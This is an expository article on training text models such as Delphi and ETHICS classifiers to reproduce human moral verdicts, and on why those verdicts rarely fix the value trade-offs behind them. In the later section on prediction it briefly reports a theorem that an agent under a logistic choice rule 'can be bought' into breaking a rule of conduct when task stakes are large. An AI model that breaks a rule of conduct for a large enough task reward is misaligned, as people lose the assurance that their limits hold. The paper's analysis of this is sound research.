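# Learning Moral Judgments and Learning Trade-offs Between Values in Machine Learning

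## Why moral verdicts do not fix the trade-offs behind them

A moral verdict is a label, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", that people give to a described act or choice. Machine learning researchers collect many such labels and train models to reproduce them. Many verdicts rest on a trade-off between values. Someone may judge that a friend ought to hear a painful truth because honesty matters more than the hurt, but would judge differently if the hurt were ten times as great. The trade-off structure of a person's judgments, also called "policy geometry", is the rule, including its weights, thresholds and interactions, that sets how much of one value the person gives up for another.

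A model can reproduce the moral verdicts in a dataset without learning the trade-offs behind them, because quite different trade-offs can produce the same verdict on every case. This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether the data fit only one set of trade-offs or several equally well. Economists faced it when they tried to infer people's preferences from their purchases, and it arises whenever a machine learns values from human answers. It matters in practice because two models that agree on every labelled case may disagree on the first case with higher stakes than any in the training data.

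### Verdicts, choices and shares

The simplest kind of data is the single verdict, one label for one described act. Delphi, a text model, learned from people's judgments of this kind. In a pairwise choice, the respondent picks one of two options, as visitors to the Moral Machine did when they decided which road users a self-driving car should spare. Both formats record which way a person judged, but not how strongly. When many people answer the same question, researchers can also record the share who chose each answer, which gives some information about strength.

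*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, observes that the usual dilemmas reduce conflict to a yes or a no and leave finer trade-offs unobserved. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, included intermediate options in a dilemma that set the lives of civilians against the lives of soldiers. Subjects could sacrifice some of the civilians to save more of the soldiers, as Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reply to Greene*. Many people chose these compromises. If they had been offered only the two extreme options, each of them would have appeared to favor one side entirely. Their judgments also passed a demanding consistency test from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, which roughly forbids choices that run in a circle.

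A case is a value conflict when no option serves all the values at stake, and the conflict is stronger the more one of them must be sacrificed. In the model Flanigan and Si (2026) present in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, each value that bears on a question adds weighted evidence for one option or the other, and the two totals are kept separate. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and close together, the person is in conflict, as when the choice is between their mother and a thousand strangers. A forced choice produces the same kind of answer in both states. More than one response can be legitimate in a real conflict, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, so the label records which option someone chose but not how close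 they came to choosing the other.

### Honesty against harm

Suppose an act increases honesty by h and causes harm k, and a judge calls it acceptable when w·h exceeds k, where w is a value weight. At w = 2, one unit of honesty justifies any harm below two units. The judge first labels four acts, written as (h, k): (4, 1) acceptable, (1, 4) wrong, (5, 2) acceptable and (2, 6) wrong. Each label sets a limit on w. The table lists these limits, the limits from two further labels, and the verdicts of a rival rule.

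| Act (h, k) | Judge's label | Limit on w | Verdict under "acceptable whenever h is at least 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | acceptable | above 0.25 | acceptable |
| (1, 4) | wrong | at most 4 | wrong |
| (5, 2) | acceptable | above 0.4 | acceptable |
| (2, 6) | wrong | at most 3 | wrong |
| (4, 4) | acceptable | above 1 | acceptable |
| (2, 3) | wrong | at most 1.5 | wrong |

The first four labels fit every w between 0.4 and 3, so a learner that settles on w = 0.5 and one that settles on w = 2 both agree with the judge on all four. But they disagree about the act (3, 3). At w = 0.5 the honesty is worth 1.5, which is less than 3, so the act is wrong, while at w = 2 it is worth 6, so the act is acceptable.

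Adding a thousand more acts like (10, 1) and (1, 10) would not narrow the range of w, since any weight between 0.1 and 10 gives the right verdict on all of them. An act with no harm, such as (5, 0), involves no conflict and fits every positive weight. Cases near the point where the judge's verdict flips, such as the last two rows of the table, do narrow the range. Since (4, 4) is acceptable and (2, 3) is wrong, w must lie between 1 and 1.5, which settles the verdict on (3, 3).

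That conclusion holds only if the judge weighs honesty against harm at all. The threshold rule "acceptable whenever h is at least 3" also matches all six labels, and it contains no trade-off, because k does not appear in it. It fits because every act with a large honesty gain happened to have a harm no greater than the gain, and every act with a small gain had a harm that exceeded it, so the honesty gain alone was enough to predict the label. Only a case that breaks this pattern can separate the two rules, however many others are added. On (5, 20), the weighted rule gives "wrong", since even at w = 1.5 the honesty is worth only 7.5, while the threshold rule gives "acceptable". A case with a small gain and an even smaller harm, such as (2, 1), would also separate them.

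A third family, lexicographic rules, decides by the most important value alone and consults the next only to break ties. A pure lexicographic rule does not fit the six labels, because a judge who put honesty first would accept all six acts, since each brings some honesty, and a judge who put harm first would reject all six. But if the judge puts honesty first and counts gains below 3 as too small to matter, the acts with those gains tie on honesty and harm decides them. Since each does some harm, they are all judged wrong, which makes this rule equivalent to the threshold rule. So the six labels are compatible both with a judge who trades honesty against harm and with one who never does. Philosophers have long argued about such orderings, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that strict priorities are often criticized for ruling out trade-offs between moral considerations. *A characterization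 of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that this rigidity is unreasonable mainly at the margin, where a trivial difference in the leading value overrides everything else, and that the rule has merit for a person who never faces marginal comparisons.

Researchers can design cases in which the stakes vary separately. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) varies the gap in beneficiaries and the strength of a commitment under controlled conditions, and compares a model's recommendations on matched cases. Good design does not remove every difficulty, though. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies multi-step tasks in which a learner tries to infer a reward function, which scores each step, from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. It proves that, under the standard assumption that people compare total reward,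 in some tasks even error-free answers can never provide enough information to recover the best course of action.

### The logistic choice rule

Shares give a way out of part of this. The logistic choice rule puts the probability that a respondent calls an act acceptable at

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·h − b·k))).

The expression a·h − b·k is a score for the act. When the score is zero, respondents split evenly, and as it rises, P approaches 1. This rule is a utility model, which gives each option a score and predicts that people choose options with higher scores more often. For pairwise choices, it is called the Bradley-Terry model. The weights a and b both affect P, and their ratio a/b is the exchange rate, the amount of harm that respondents treat as equal to one unit of honesty. This ratio corresponds to w above.

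Suppose that in a new group of respondents, unrelated to the first judge, 73 percent call (2, 2) acceptable and 50 percent call (1, 2) acceptable. A share of 0.73 corresponds to a score of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so 2a − 2b = 1. A share of 0.50 corresponds to a score of 0, so a − 2b = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 1, and then b = 0.5. The exchange rate is therefore 2, a single value from two questions, whereas six verdicts gave only a range.

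The two shares fix the exchange rate only if the rule is right. With two shares and two unknowns, the rule always fits exactly, whatever people are doing, so testing it requires a third share. With these weights, the rule predicts that 95 percent will accept (4, 2). If the actual figure were 60 percent, the exchange rate of 2 would be an artefact of the formula.

Many datasets keep only the majority label for each case. The act (2, 2) is then labeled "acceptable", which shows only that the exchange rate is above 1. A share of 0.99 would have produced the same label. The act (1, 2) is a tie, so a coin toss has to decide its label. Depending on the toss, the two labels together show only that the exchange rate is above 2 or that it is between 1 and 2.

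How much of this loss remains depends on the number and variety of cases. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study a model in which several labellers apply the same weights with logistic noise. A learner that uses every label recovers both the ratio of the weights and their overall size. A learner that sees only majority labels eventually recovers the ratio too, provided the cases spread evenly in all directions, but it learns more slowly and overstates the size of the weights by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers. The honesty example shows the same pattern. If many separate panels of nine people voted on (2, 2), about 93 percent of the panels would return "acceptable", against 73 percent of individuals, while panels on (1, 2) would still split evenly. A logistic fit to the panel votes gives a of about 2.6 and b of about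 1.3. This preserves the exchange rate of 2, but makes the model's predictions of any one person's answer much too confident. Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels hold up better when the learner has assumed the wrong choice rule.

Psychologists have used the logistic rule for years to measure how people weigh harm against money. In a common task, a person can earn more money by letting themselves or somebody else receive more electric shocks. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* gives the value of the harmful option as (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs, where Δm is the extra money, Δs the extra shocks and κ the person's harm aversion. A person with κ = 0 accepts any number of shocks for a profit, while one with κ near 1 refuses even one more shock for a huge sum. One shock weighs as much as four units of money at κ = 0.8 and a quarter of a unit at κ = 0.2. A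 version of this model in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* correctly predicted 84 and 85 percent of choices in two studies. So the same fit can both predict people's choices and estimate how they weigh harm against money, at least when the experimenter sets both stakes in countable units.

### Three questions for any study

Readers can ask three questions about any claim that a model has learned human moral judgment. Does the model predict verdicts on cases left out of its training? Does the study recover the weights or thresholds behind the verdicts? Do those weights or thresholds hold when the stakes or the context change?

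Nearly every study measures how well a model predicts verdicts. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to split the data in two, fit the model on one part and measure its errors on the other. Both parts come from the same source, so if acts like (5, 20) are missing from one, they are almost certainly missing from the other, and the threshold rule gets a perfect score. Accuracy also has to be compared with the best achievable accuracy, because 80 percent may be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another. If people split 73 to 27 on a case, for example, no model that sees only the case can correctly predict individual answers more than 73 percent of the time. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is how much of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction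 a model closes.

A learner can make good choices on average without recovering people's weights accurately, as a simulation by Flanigan and Si shows. They created 40 artificial people, each with known weights on five features, and had a learner infer the weights from forced pairwise choices, assuming that the logistic rule always held. The simulated people followed that rule when they had a clear preference. When they were indifferent or in conflict, they tossed a coin, went by their most important decisive feature, or favoured the candidate who most resembled themselves. The errors in the learned weights were then between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible. Among people who fell back on their top feature, the learner gave that feature too much weight in 38 runs out of 40. Yet the choices based on these weights were nearly as good as the right ones, losing on average 0.5 to 2.6 percent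 of the value at stake. In the worst single case the loss was 17 to 39 percent, which an average over ordinary cases would not have revealed.

The logistic rule can fail when the stakes grow. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) states this weakness as a theorem about an agent that chooses between finishing a task and keeping a rule of conduct. If the task has any positive weight, a large enough task will push the probability of breaking the rule towards 1, even where people never accept a breach, so the agent "can be bought". The same happens in the honesty example. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, respondents almost never accept a harm of 20 for an honesty gain of 5, and the formula predicts that they would almost always accept it for a gain of 25. That may be correct, but if they regard a harm of 20 as out of bounds, the formula is wrong at high stakes, however well it did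 on small ones.

Brennan and colleagues work through an artificial environment with 144 combinations of task stakes and conduct stakes, each running up to 3. The imagined humans trade one against the other when conduct stakes are below 2, but never reward the task in the 60 combinations where conduct stakes are 2 or higher. The best-fitting logistic weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With these weights, an agent facing conduct stakes of 2.5 would keep the rule more often than not for any task in the grid, but would break it more often than not once task stakes exceeded about 3.4.

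A flexible model has no fixed formula to get wrong, but it can still transfer worse than a model that has one. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared standard economic models of risk with two flexible algorithms at predicting how much money people would accept in place of a lottery. Within a single group of subjects, the flexible algorithms did slightly better. When the researchers fitted a model on some groups and tested it on others, its error, as a multiple of the best achievable, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for a leading economic model and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. The gap nearly vanished when every group had faced the same lotteries, so the problem came more from new lotteries than from new people. These figures are for choices about money and should not be carried over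 to moral choices, but (5, 20) is new to a model in the same way as those lotteries.

Context can also shift the weights people give to different values. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimates harm aversion separately for shocks to oneself and shocks to another person, and within each for decisions about gains and about losses, so the weight can differ across the four cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that many participants who chose between patients weighted the patients' features noticeably differently from one session to the next. For such people, a single exchange rate is at best an average, and a model that departs from it may be reproducing their judgments accurately.

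### Whether good prediction is enough

Some researchers would say that if a model predicts verdicts well over enough varied cases, it has whatever matters in the trade-off structure, even if nobody can write that structure down. Two papers give the premise serious support. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that once a dataset is large enough, a flexible learning algorithm comes closer to the true function behind people's answers than the noisy answers themselves do, though they then use the algorithm to improve a model with explicit weights. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that pairwise choices alone can identify a unique preference as the number of choices grows, even if the person sometimes errs, so long as they pick the option they prefer more than half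 the time.

The proof requires three conditions. The options in the experiment must come arbitrarily close to every possible option. The preference must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the options does not overturn a clear choice. It must also have no broad regions of indifference, because complete indifference is consistent with any choices. A strict lexicographic rule, such as one that compares options on honesty and uses harm only to break ties, is not continuous. When two options tie on honesty, even the smallest change in honesty can reverse the choice. The theorem therefore does not cover lexicographic rules, which are among those that researchers studying moral trade-offs would most want to detect.

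The honesty example supports the opposing view when the labeled cases cover the relevant range of acts. Suppose the first judge labels every whole-number act with h up to 10 and k up to 20. The threshold rule now fails on dozens of these acts. A model that predicts all the labels must put the boundary between acceptable and wrong in the right place, and anyone can estimate the weight from its predictions. If the verdict at h = 10 flips between k = 12 and k = 13, then w lies between 1.2 and 1.3. This works whether or not the model represents w internally. Good prediction is enough for a user who needs only verdicts on acts within that range.

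Even full coverage of a range doesn't fix the trade-off beyond it, since a judge who refuses every harm above 30 would have given the same labels. The number of combinations to label also grows quickly. Two values at twenty levels each make 400 combinations, and six values make 64 million. Real cases reach a model as descriptions in words, without numbers for h and k, so it is hard even to check which combinations a dataset has left out.

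## Delphi and ETHICS: text models trained on labelled verdicts

Two projects of the early 2020s set the pattern for training text models on moral verdicts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios labelled by crowdworkers, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). A year later, the Allen Institute for AI launched Delphi, an online model that judges everyday acts such as skipping work when sick. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi was trained, partly on data from ETHICS. Both projects produced models that predict many verdicts well, but their data contain little that would teach a model how far one value should give way to another. Some of Delphi's mistakes are what one would expect from a model that never learned this.

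### How the Allen Institute built Delphi

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.67 million examples that Jiang and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. About 1.45 million of them come from Social Chemistry. For that dataset, crowdworkers read everyday situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. The action in each rule became the case, with the judgment as its label. Another 144,000 examples come from Moral Stories, in which a character either follows a norm or breaks it. Smaller shares come from ETHICS, a set of social media posts that crowdworkers had checked for offensiveness, and Scruples, whose annotators picked the less ethical of two actions.

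The examples far outnumber the human judgments behind them. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and the researchers turned each into about five examples on average by rephrasing the action as a question, adding the situation it came from or changing the form of the verb. They also used a program to reverse the rules, pairing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with a version beginning "it is rude", and trained the model to agree with one and reject the other. These changes help a model handle different wordings, but they add no information about how strongly anyone held a view.

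The researchers started from Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 with extra training on commonsense questions. After further training on the Norm Bank, the model takes in a description and outputs one of three labels, plus a short phrase such as "it's rude". The labels are positive, negative and discretionary, the last for acts that are up to the individual. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critical audit of Delphi, write the usual training goal for such a model as minimizing

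−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where sₙ is a description and jₙ the judgment that somebody gave. The sum is small when the model assigns high probability to the recorded judgments. Stakes and weights appear nowhere in it. A network might come to weigh values internally if that helped it predict labels, but a shortcut that predicts the same labels equally well does just as well in training.

Jiang and colleagues knew that values conflict. Their example is lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a norm against lying conflicts with a norm against hurting people. They preferred examples to rules because hand-written rules break down in messy situations, and because they did not want to impose their own principles. They based this approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which involves collecting many people's judgments of many cases and looking for common patterns.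 Rawls also wanted a theorist to state those patterns as general principles and extend them to new cases. Delphi extends the patterns to new cases, but nobody has stated them as principles, which would have shown any trade-offs between values.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8 percent is the average of its scores on 1,000 descriptions and 1,000 yes/no statements. For each case, three crowdworkers judged whether the model's phrase was a plausible verdict, and the majority decided. Delphi passed on 91.2 percent of the descriptions and 94.3 percent of the statements.

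Delphi chose the correct label out of three 80.4 percent of the time, against 40.6 percent for always guessing the most common label. If positive ("good") and discretionary ("up to you") count as one label, Delphi's accuracy rises to 93.5 percent and the guessing baseline to 66.1 percent. So in about two thirds of its errors on three labels, Delphi confused positive with discretionary. The researchers had a fair reason to merge the two, since it hardly matters whether eating apples is good or merely allowed. But the discretionary label can cover both the indifference and the conflict that Flanigan and Si distinguish.

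Delphi also needed surprisingly little data. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, reports that the model reached 86.9 percent with 0.1 percent of the training examples, about 1,400. Adding the other 1.39 million raised this only to 93.2 percent. A plausible explanation is that most of the Norm Bank consists of easy cases, which a model with some commonsense knowledge can judge after a little training. These cases are like the acts (10, 1) and (1, 10) in the honesty example, whose verdicts fit almost any weight.

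Both papers compare Delphi with general language models of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with 30 examples in its prompt. In the journal version, GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. The researchers concluded that models needed explicit moral teaching. That was a reasonable inference about those models, but it should not be applied to current ones.

### Verdicts that change as details are added

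The most relevant test in the Delphi papers uses cases that the researchers wrote by adding or changing details of a simple act. For example, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Delphi's outputs followed this pattern. Its accuracy on all 259 cases was 88.7 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the best version of GPT-3 the researchers tried. GPT-3's verdict tended to stay the same when the details changed, so its verdict on mowing the lawn at night was negative even for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

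For the journal version, Jiang and colleagues also compared how Delphi's output and people's judgments shifted when a detail was added. Delphi's output always shifted in the same direction as people's judgments, which is good evidence that it had learned which details count for an act and which count against it. But a trade-off also depends on how much each detail counts, and Delphi matched both the direction and the size of the shift in only 74.5 percent of cases.

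Even a perfect score would have left the trade-off unresolved, because most of the published examples vary what is at stake but not how much. Saving a child justifies killing a bear, but the examples do not show how likely the danger must be, or whether saving the child from a broken arm would be enough. A few do vary an amount, such as letting a baby cry for a short moment or for a long time, but two durations are too few to locate a threshold. The researchers ran into the same problem with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their view that being in a hurry never excuses running a red light, and adds that an emergency might. The two cases differ mainly in urgency, so a model needs some idea of how urgent a reason must be before it outweighs the law.

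When people varied a number, the results were odd. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practicing drums as "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon and "rude" at 12:30. Users of the website tried larger ranges. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. These four answers are consistent with each other, since the verdict never improves as the sum grows. They imply a threshold for wasteful spending between $15 million and $15 billion, though few people would put it there. Even a sensible threshold would not yield an exchange rate, because only one quantity changes in the series.

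In its best-known mistake, Delphi rejected genocide but accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues explain that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions sometimes flipped the verdict on a terrible one. Job creation does count in favor of most acts, so the phrase pushed the output in the right direction, but the model did not account for the benefit being far too small to justify genocide.

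The journal version lists cost-benefit trade-offs, such as "mass genocide for greater good", among the topics that the Norm Bank under-represents. To fill the gaps, the researchers took 78,131 questions that people had submitted to the public website, collected new judgments on them and trained an improved model, Delphi+. Most of these questions concerned gender, race or other social identities, and the main reported gain was a drop in bias against particular groups. Adding verdicts on extreme conflicts may stop a model from approving of genocide, but it doesn't by itself provide the graded cases that would show the point at which people's verdicts change.

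Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid system that comes closer to explicit weighing. It breaks an event, such as shooting a bear to save your child, into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole event, on paraphrases of it and on each part. It adds verdicts from ten hand-written principles, such as "do not kill". Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases get a weight of 3, and all other verdicts get a weight of 1. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on development data. Many of the verdicts contradict each other, so an optimization program looks for the contradiction-free subset with the greatest total weight, and the majority in that subset decides the final verdict.

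These weights apply to sources of judgment rather than to values, so a verdict from the rule against killing counts exactly as much as one from the rule against deceiving. One rule does compare two values, since it treats an act as probably neutral if the act implies protecting life more strongly than it implies killing. It measures strength by counting keywords in machine-generated inferences about the event. In effect, the engineers decided that one keyword for protecting life offsets one for killing, without using human judgments about bears and children. The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on difficult questions from the website and lowered it by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank.

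### ETHICS and its ranked pairs

ETHICS has five parts, four of which take their names from ideas in moral philosophy. The fifth, commonsense morality, contains stories in which a character describes something they did, and the model labels it as wrong or not. Some stories are a sentence or two from crowdworkers, and others are several paragraphs from Reddit. The dataset excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many cases in which strong values conflict. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same five categories, goes further and excludes every example on which its annotators were split.

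Jiang and colleagues used ETHICS to see whether Delphi's training carried over to other moral tasks. They trained Delphi and the plain T5-11B model on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. The table shows the percentage each model got correct on the regular test sets.

| Part | What the cases concern | What must be right to score | Delphi | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Impartial treatment and what people deserve | All 4 cases in a group | 55.6 | 33.9 |
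| Deontology | Obligations | All 4 cases in a group | 49.6 | 16.9 |
| Virtue ethics | Character traits | All 5 cases in a group | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | The order of one pair | 84.9 | 82.8 |
| Commonsense morality | Acts in short and long stories | A single case | 81.0 | 69.9 |

The scores in the first three rows are low partly because a model gets no credit for a group if it misjudges any case in it. Each group consists of slightly different versions of the same case, which makes it harder to guess from the general topic. The gain on utilitarianism is the smallest in the table, so training on 1.7 million verdicts about right and wrong apparently helps little in judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant. The gain was larger on a harder test set, where Delphi scored 76.0 and T5-11B scored 70.4.

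The format of the utilitarianism part of ETHICS seems best suited to trade-offs because annotators order two scenarios by pleasantness instead of labelling each one. The model learns a scoring function that should give the more pleasant scenario the higher score. The standard training method applies the logistic rule to the difference between the two scores, and a well-trained model can rank scenarios that no annotator compared.

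Suppose nothing happens on one afternoon, you find $10 on a second, you miss your bus on a third, and you find $10 and miss your bus on a fourth. If the money adds v to an afternoon's score and the missed bus subtracts c, the scores are 0, v, −c and v − c. Five of the six possible pairs have the same order for any positive v and c, so a model can rank them correctly if it has learned only that finding money is pleasant and missing a bus is not. The remaining pair compares the uneventful afternoon with the one that has both events, and its label shows only whether v is larger than c. A model could therefore rank at least five of the six pairs correctly without having learned how many dollars make up for a missed bus.

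The size of the scores does not help much either. The training loss for a correctly ranked pair is about 0.31 when the scores differ by 1, and 0.13 when they differ by 2. If a function ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss without changing any ranking, so the final scale depends on when training stops. Data on disagreement among annotators would limit the scale, as the shares did in the honesty example, but a dataset with one agreed order per pair contains none.

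Somebody could still test the finished function on scenarios that combine $5, $10 or $50 with delays of various lengths, and look for combinations with equal scores. These would give an exchange rate between money and waiting, but another function with the same accuracy might give a very different one. The rate would also be for only one person's pleasure. Honesty, fairness and promises affect the score only so far as they make a scenario more or less pleasant, so the function need not represent how people weigh them against harm.

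### Objections and the authors' replies

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's descriptions give almost no context, as in "stealing money if you are bored". They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, which suggests that missing context can change the verdict. The philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, found the same problem in ETHICS. They relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts based on moral theories (utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics), and judged that 17 percent of the utilitarianism prompts and 8 percent of the deontology prompts needed more context before anyone could answer them.

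This objection is especially serious for trade-offs. Suppose two annotators both count honesty twice as heavily as harm. If a snippet mentions a painful truth without giving details, one may picture slight embarrassment and the other a ruined marriage, so they'll give opposite labels. Two annotators with very different weights may also agree because they pictured different things. However many of these labels we collect, we can't separate the annotators' weights from the stakes they imagined.

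Many of Delphi's training examples do supply context by attaching a situation or an intention to the act. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of bare acts and acts in context reached 89.7 percent, while one trained on seven times as many bare acts reached 87.1 percent, so adding context can help more than adding examples. But the context is still given in words, and it seldom specifies how large a harm or benefit is.

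A second criticism is that many of the labels are not moral judgments, as Talat and colleagues point out. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is a health matter, and it gave the same answer, "you shouldn't", for Mormons drinking coffee and for pregnant women drinking coffee. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin report that 18 percent of the deontology prompts they checked could be answered just by noticing that something was physically impossible. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. This defence is fair for etiquette and perhaps for religious rules, but weak for allergies. If "bad" sometimes means cruel and sometimes means unhealthy, any weights behind the label mix several kinds of concern.

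Some labels may be wrong. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowdworkers' order in 19 of 100 utilitarianism pairs. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 27 percent, and training in philosophy does not obviously make someone a better judge of which scenario is more pleasant. Still, with this much disagreement, a score in the high eighties may partly reflect the original annotators' tastes. They also argue that the parts of ETHICS named after moral theories do not test those theories. A utilitarian, for instance, can also favor following rules if doing so has the best consequences. The theories differ in how they justify a rule and when they allow exceptions, and a prompt that checks only whether a model can follow the rule does not test those differences.

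The most direct evidence of shortcuts comes from contrast sets, which are test cases altered slightly so that the correct answer changes. In a 2024 project for an AI alignment course, Ben Fitzgerald made such edits to cases from Moral Stories, the second-largest source of the Norm Bank. Classifiers trained on that dataset had scored 99.8 percent. After edits as small as three to five words, their accuracy fell to as low as 51 percent, close to chance for two labels. Hinting in the text that a case already fitted one label lowered accuracy to 77 percent. Attaching a misleading social norm to a case lowered it only to 98.8 percent, which suggests that the classifiers relied little on the norm and mainly on the wording of the action.

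The 51 percent figure is the worst result from a four-week student project, and the classifiers tested were not Delphi, which did much better on the 259 cases its own creators wrote. Still, the result shows that a near-perfect score on held-out cases can mean little. A classifier that misses the few words that decide a case has not learned what the verdict depends on, and it cannot handle a trade-off between two considerations.

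Talat and colleagues also reject averaging moral judgments. They argue that averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight to measure, whereas morality has no such measurable answer, and majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that a model trained on conflicting views will inevitably contradict itself, and that any system that issues moral judgments prescribes behavior, even if its makers don't intend it to.

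Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's opinions, as the World Values Survey does, and that nobody takes a survey for an order. They also point out that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles. This seems right about philosophy, but they concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical methods require, so the reply defends the data more than the model. Averaging annotators' judgments can also misrepresent how they make trade-offs. If half the annotators would never accept a lie and half would accept one to prevent mild harm, a model trained on their combined labels may follow a rule that none of them holds.

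### What later work changed

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations still focus mainly on whether language models agree with human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios, though some newer tests examine the reasons a model gives and the features it identifies.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, studied how such training generalizes. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to name the moral foundation behind a situation, which is the broad kind of value at stake, such as fairness or respect for authority. It did much better on the training cases than on new ones. The researchers then simplified the task to two categories and increased the training data from 1,000 to 210,000 cases. On Social Chemistry, accuracy on new cases did not improve, while in the ordinary task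 of telling positive reviews from negative ones, it rose toward 100 percent. They explain that cases with the same moral basis can be worded very differently. Kicking a child out of his birthday party and hiding marijuana from one's mother both fall under authority, but the descriptions share hardly any words. A model that relies on similar wording will therefore handle a new case correctly only if it has seen one like it.

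They also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write verdicts. Mistral's verdicts on Social Chemistry overlapped about twice as much with the human wording when the model first named the moral foundation (a score of 0.464 against 0.230). Naming the foundation adds detail to the label by identifying which value is involved. The labels still can't show how to trade one foundation off against another, because Liu and colleagues kept only situations that involve a single foundation.

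MoralReason trains a model on reasoning from several ethical frameworks, so the model learns the steps toward a verdict as well as the verdict. This could teach it a real trade-off rule. A model that reasons as a utilitarian should change its verdict on a lie once the lie prevents enough harm, while one that follows a strict duty of honesty should never change it. Agreement with each framework on ordinary cases would not show that the model had learned this, because the frameworks often agree on those cases. A test would need to increase the harm prevented in steps and check that the verdict changes only where the framework requires it. Even a model that passed would have learned the rule from the framework rather than from people's judgments.

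Researchers could also train a classifier to output a distribution over ethical theories instead of a single label. An output of 60 percent utilitarian and 40 percent deontological could represent either the weight given to each theory or the classifier's uncertainty about which theory fits the case. Either way, the output is still a label, though a more detailed one, because it does not determine what the verdict would be if the harm doubled. To get evidence about a trade-off, researchers could increase the number of lives at stake in one dilemma and record how the percentages move and when the verdict changes.

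## Everyday dilemmas: agreement with people and the reasons behind it

Delphi learned mostly from data with one label per case, which hides how divided people were. That division is visible on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where users describe a conflict from their own lives and dozens of others reply with a verdict and a reason. Researchers use these posts to compare models' verdicts with the full range of human opinion, and to check whether the verdicts change when the same story is told differently. Listing the values behind a person's verdict isn't enough to show how they traded those values off, because the list leaves out how much each one counted.

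### Agreement falls as people divide

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from forum posts written between July and December 2024. Language models were probably trained on much of the forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's jargon. They kept the 1,618 retellings (7.2 percent) that GPT-4o-mini did not flag as resembling the forum's posts in any of three attempts. These dilemmas have 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. Every judgment consists of a verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, and a written reason.

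The retelling also reduced a bias toward the narrator. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90 percent of them sided with the narrator, but much less well when more than 90 percent sided against the narrator. On the retold versions, the models matched the commenters about equally well in both cases.

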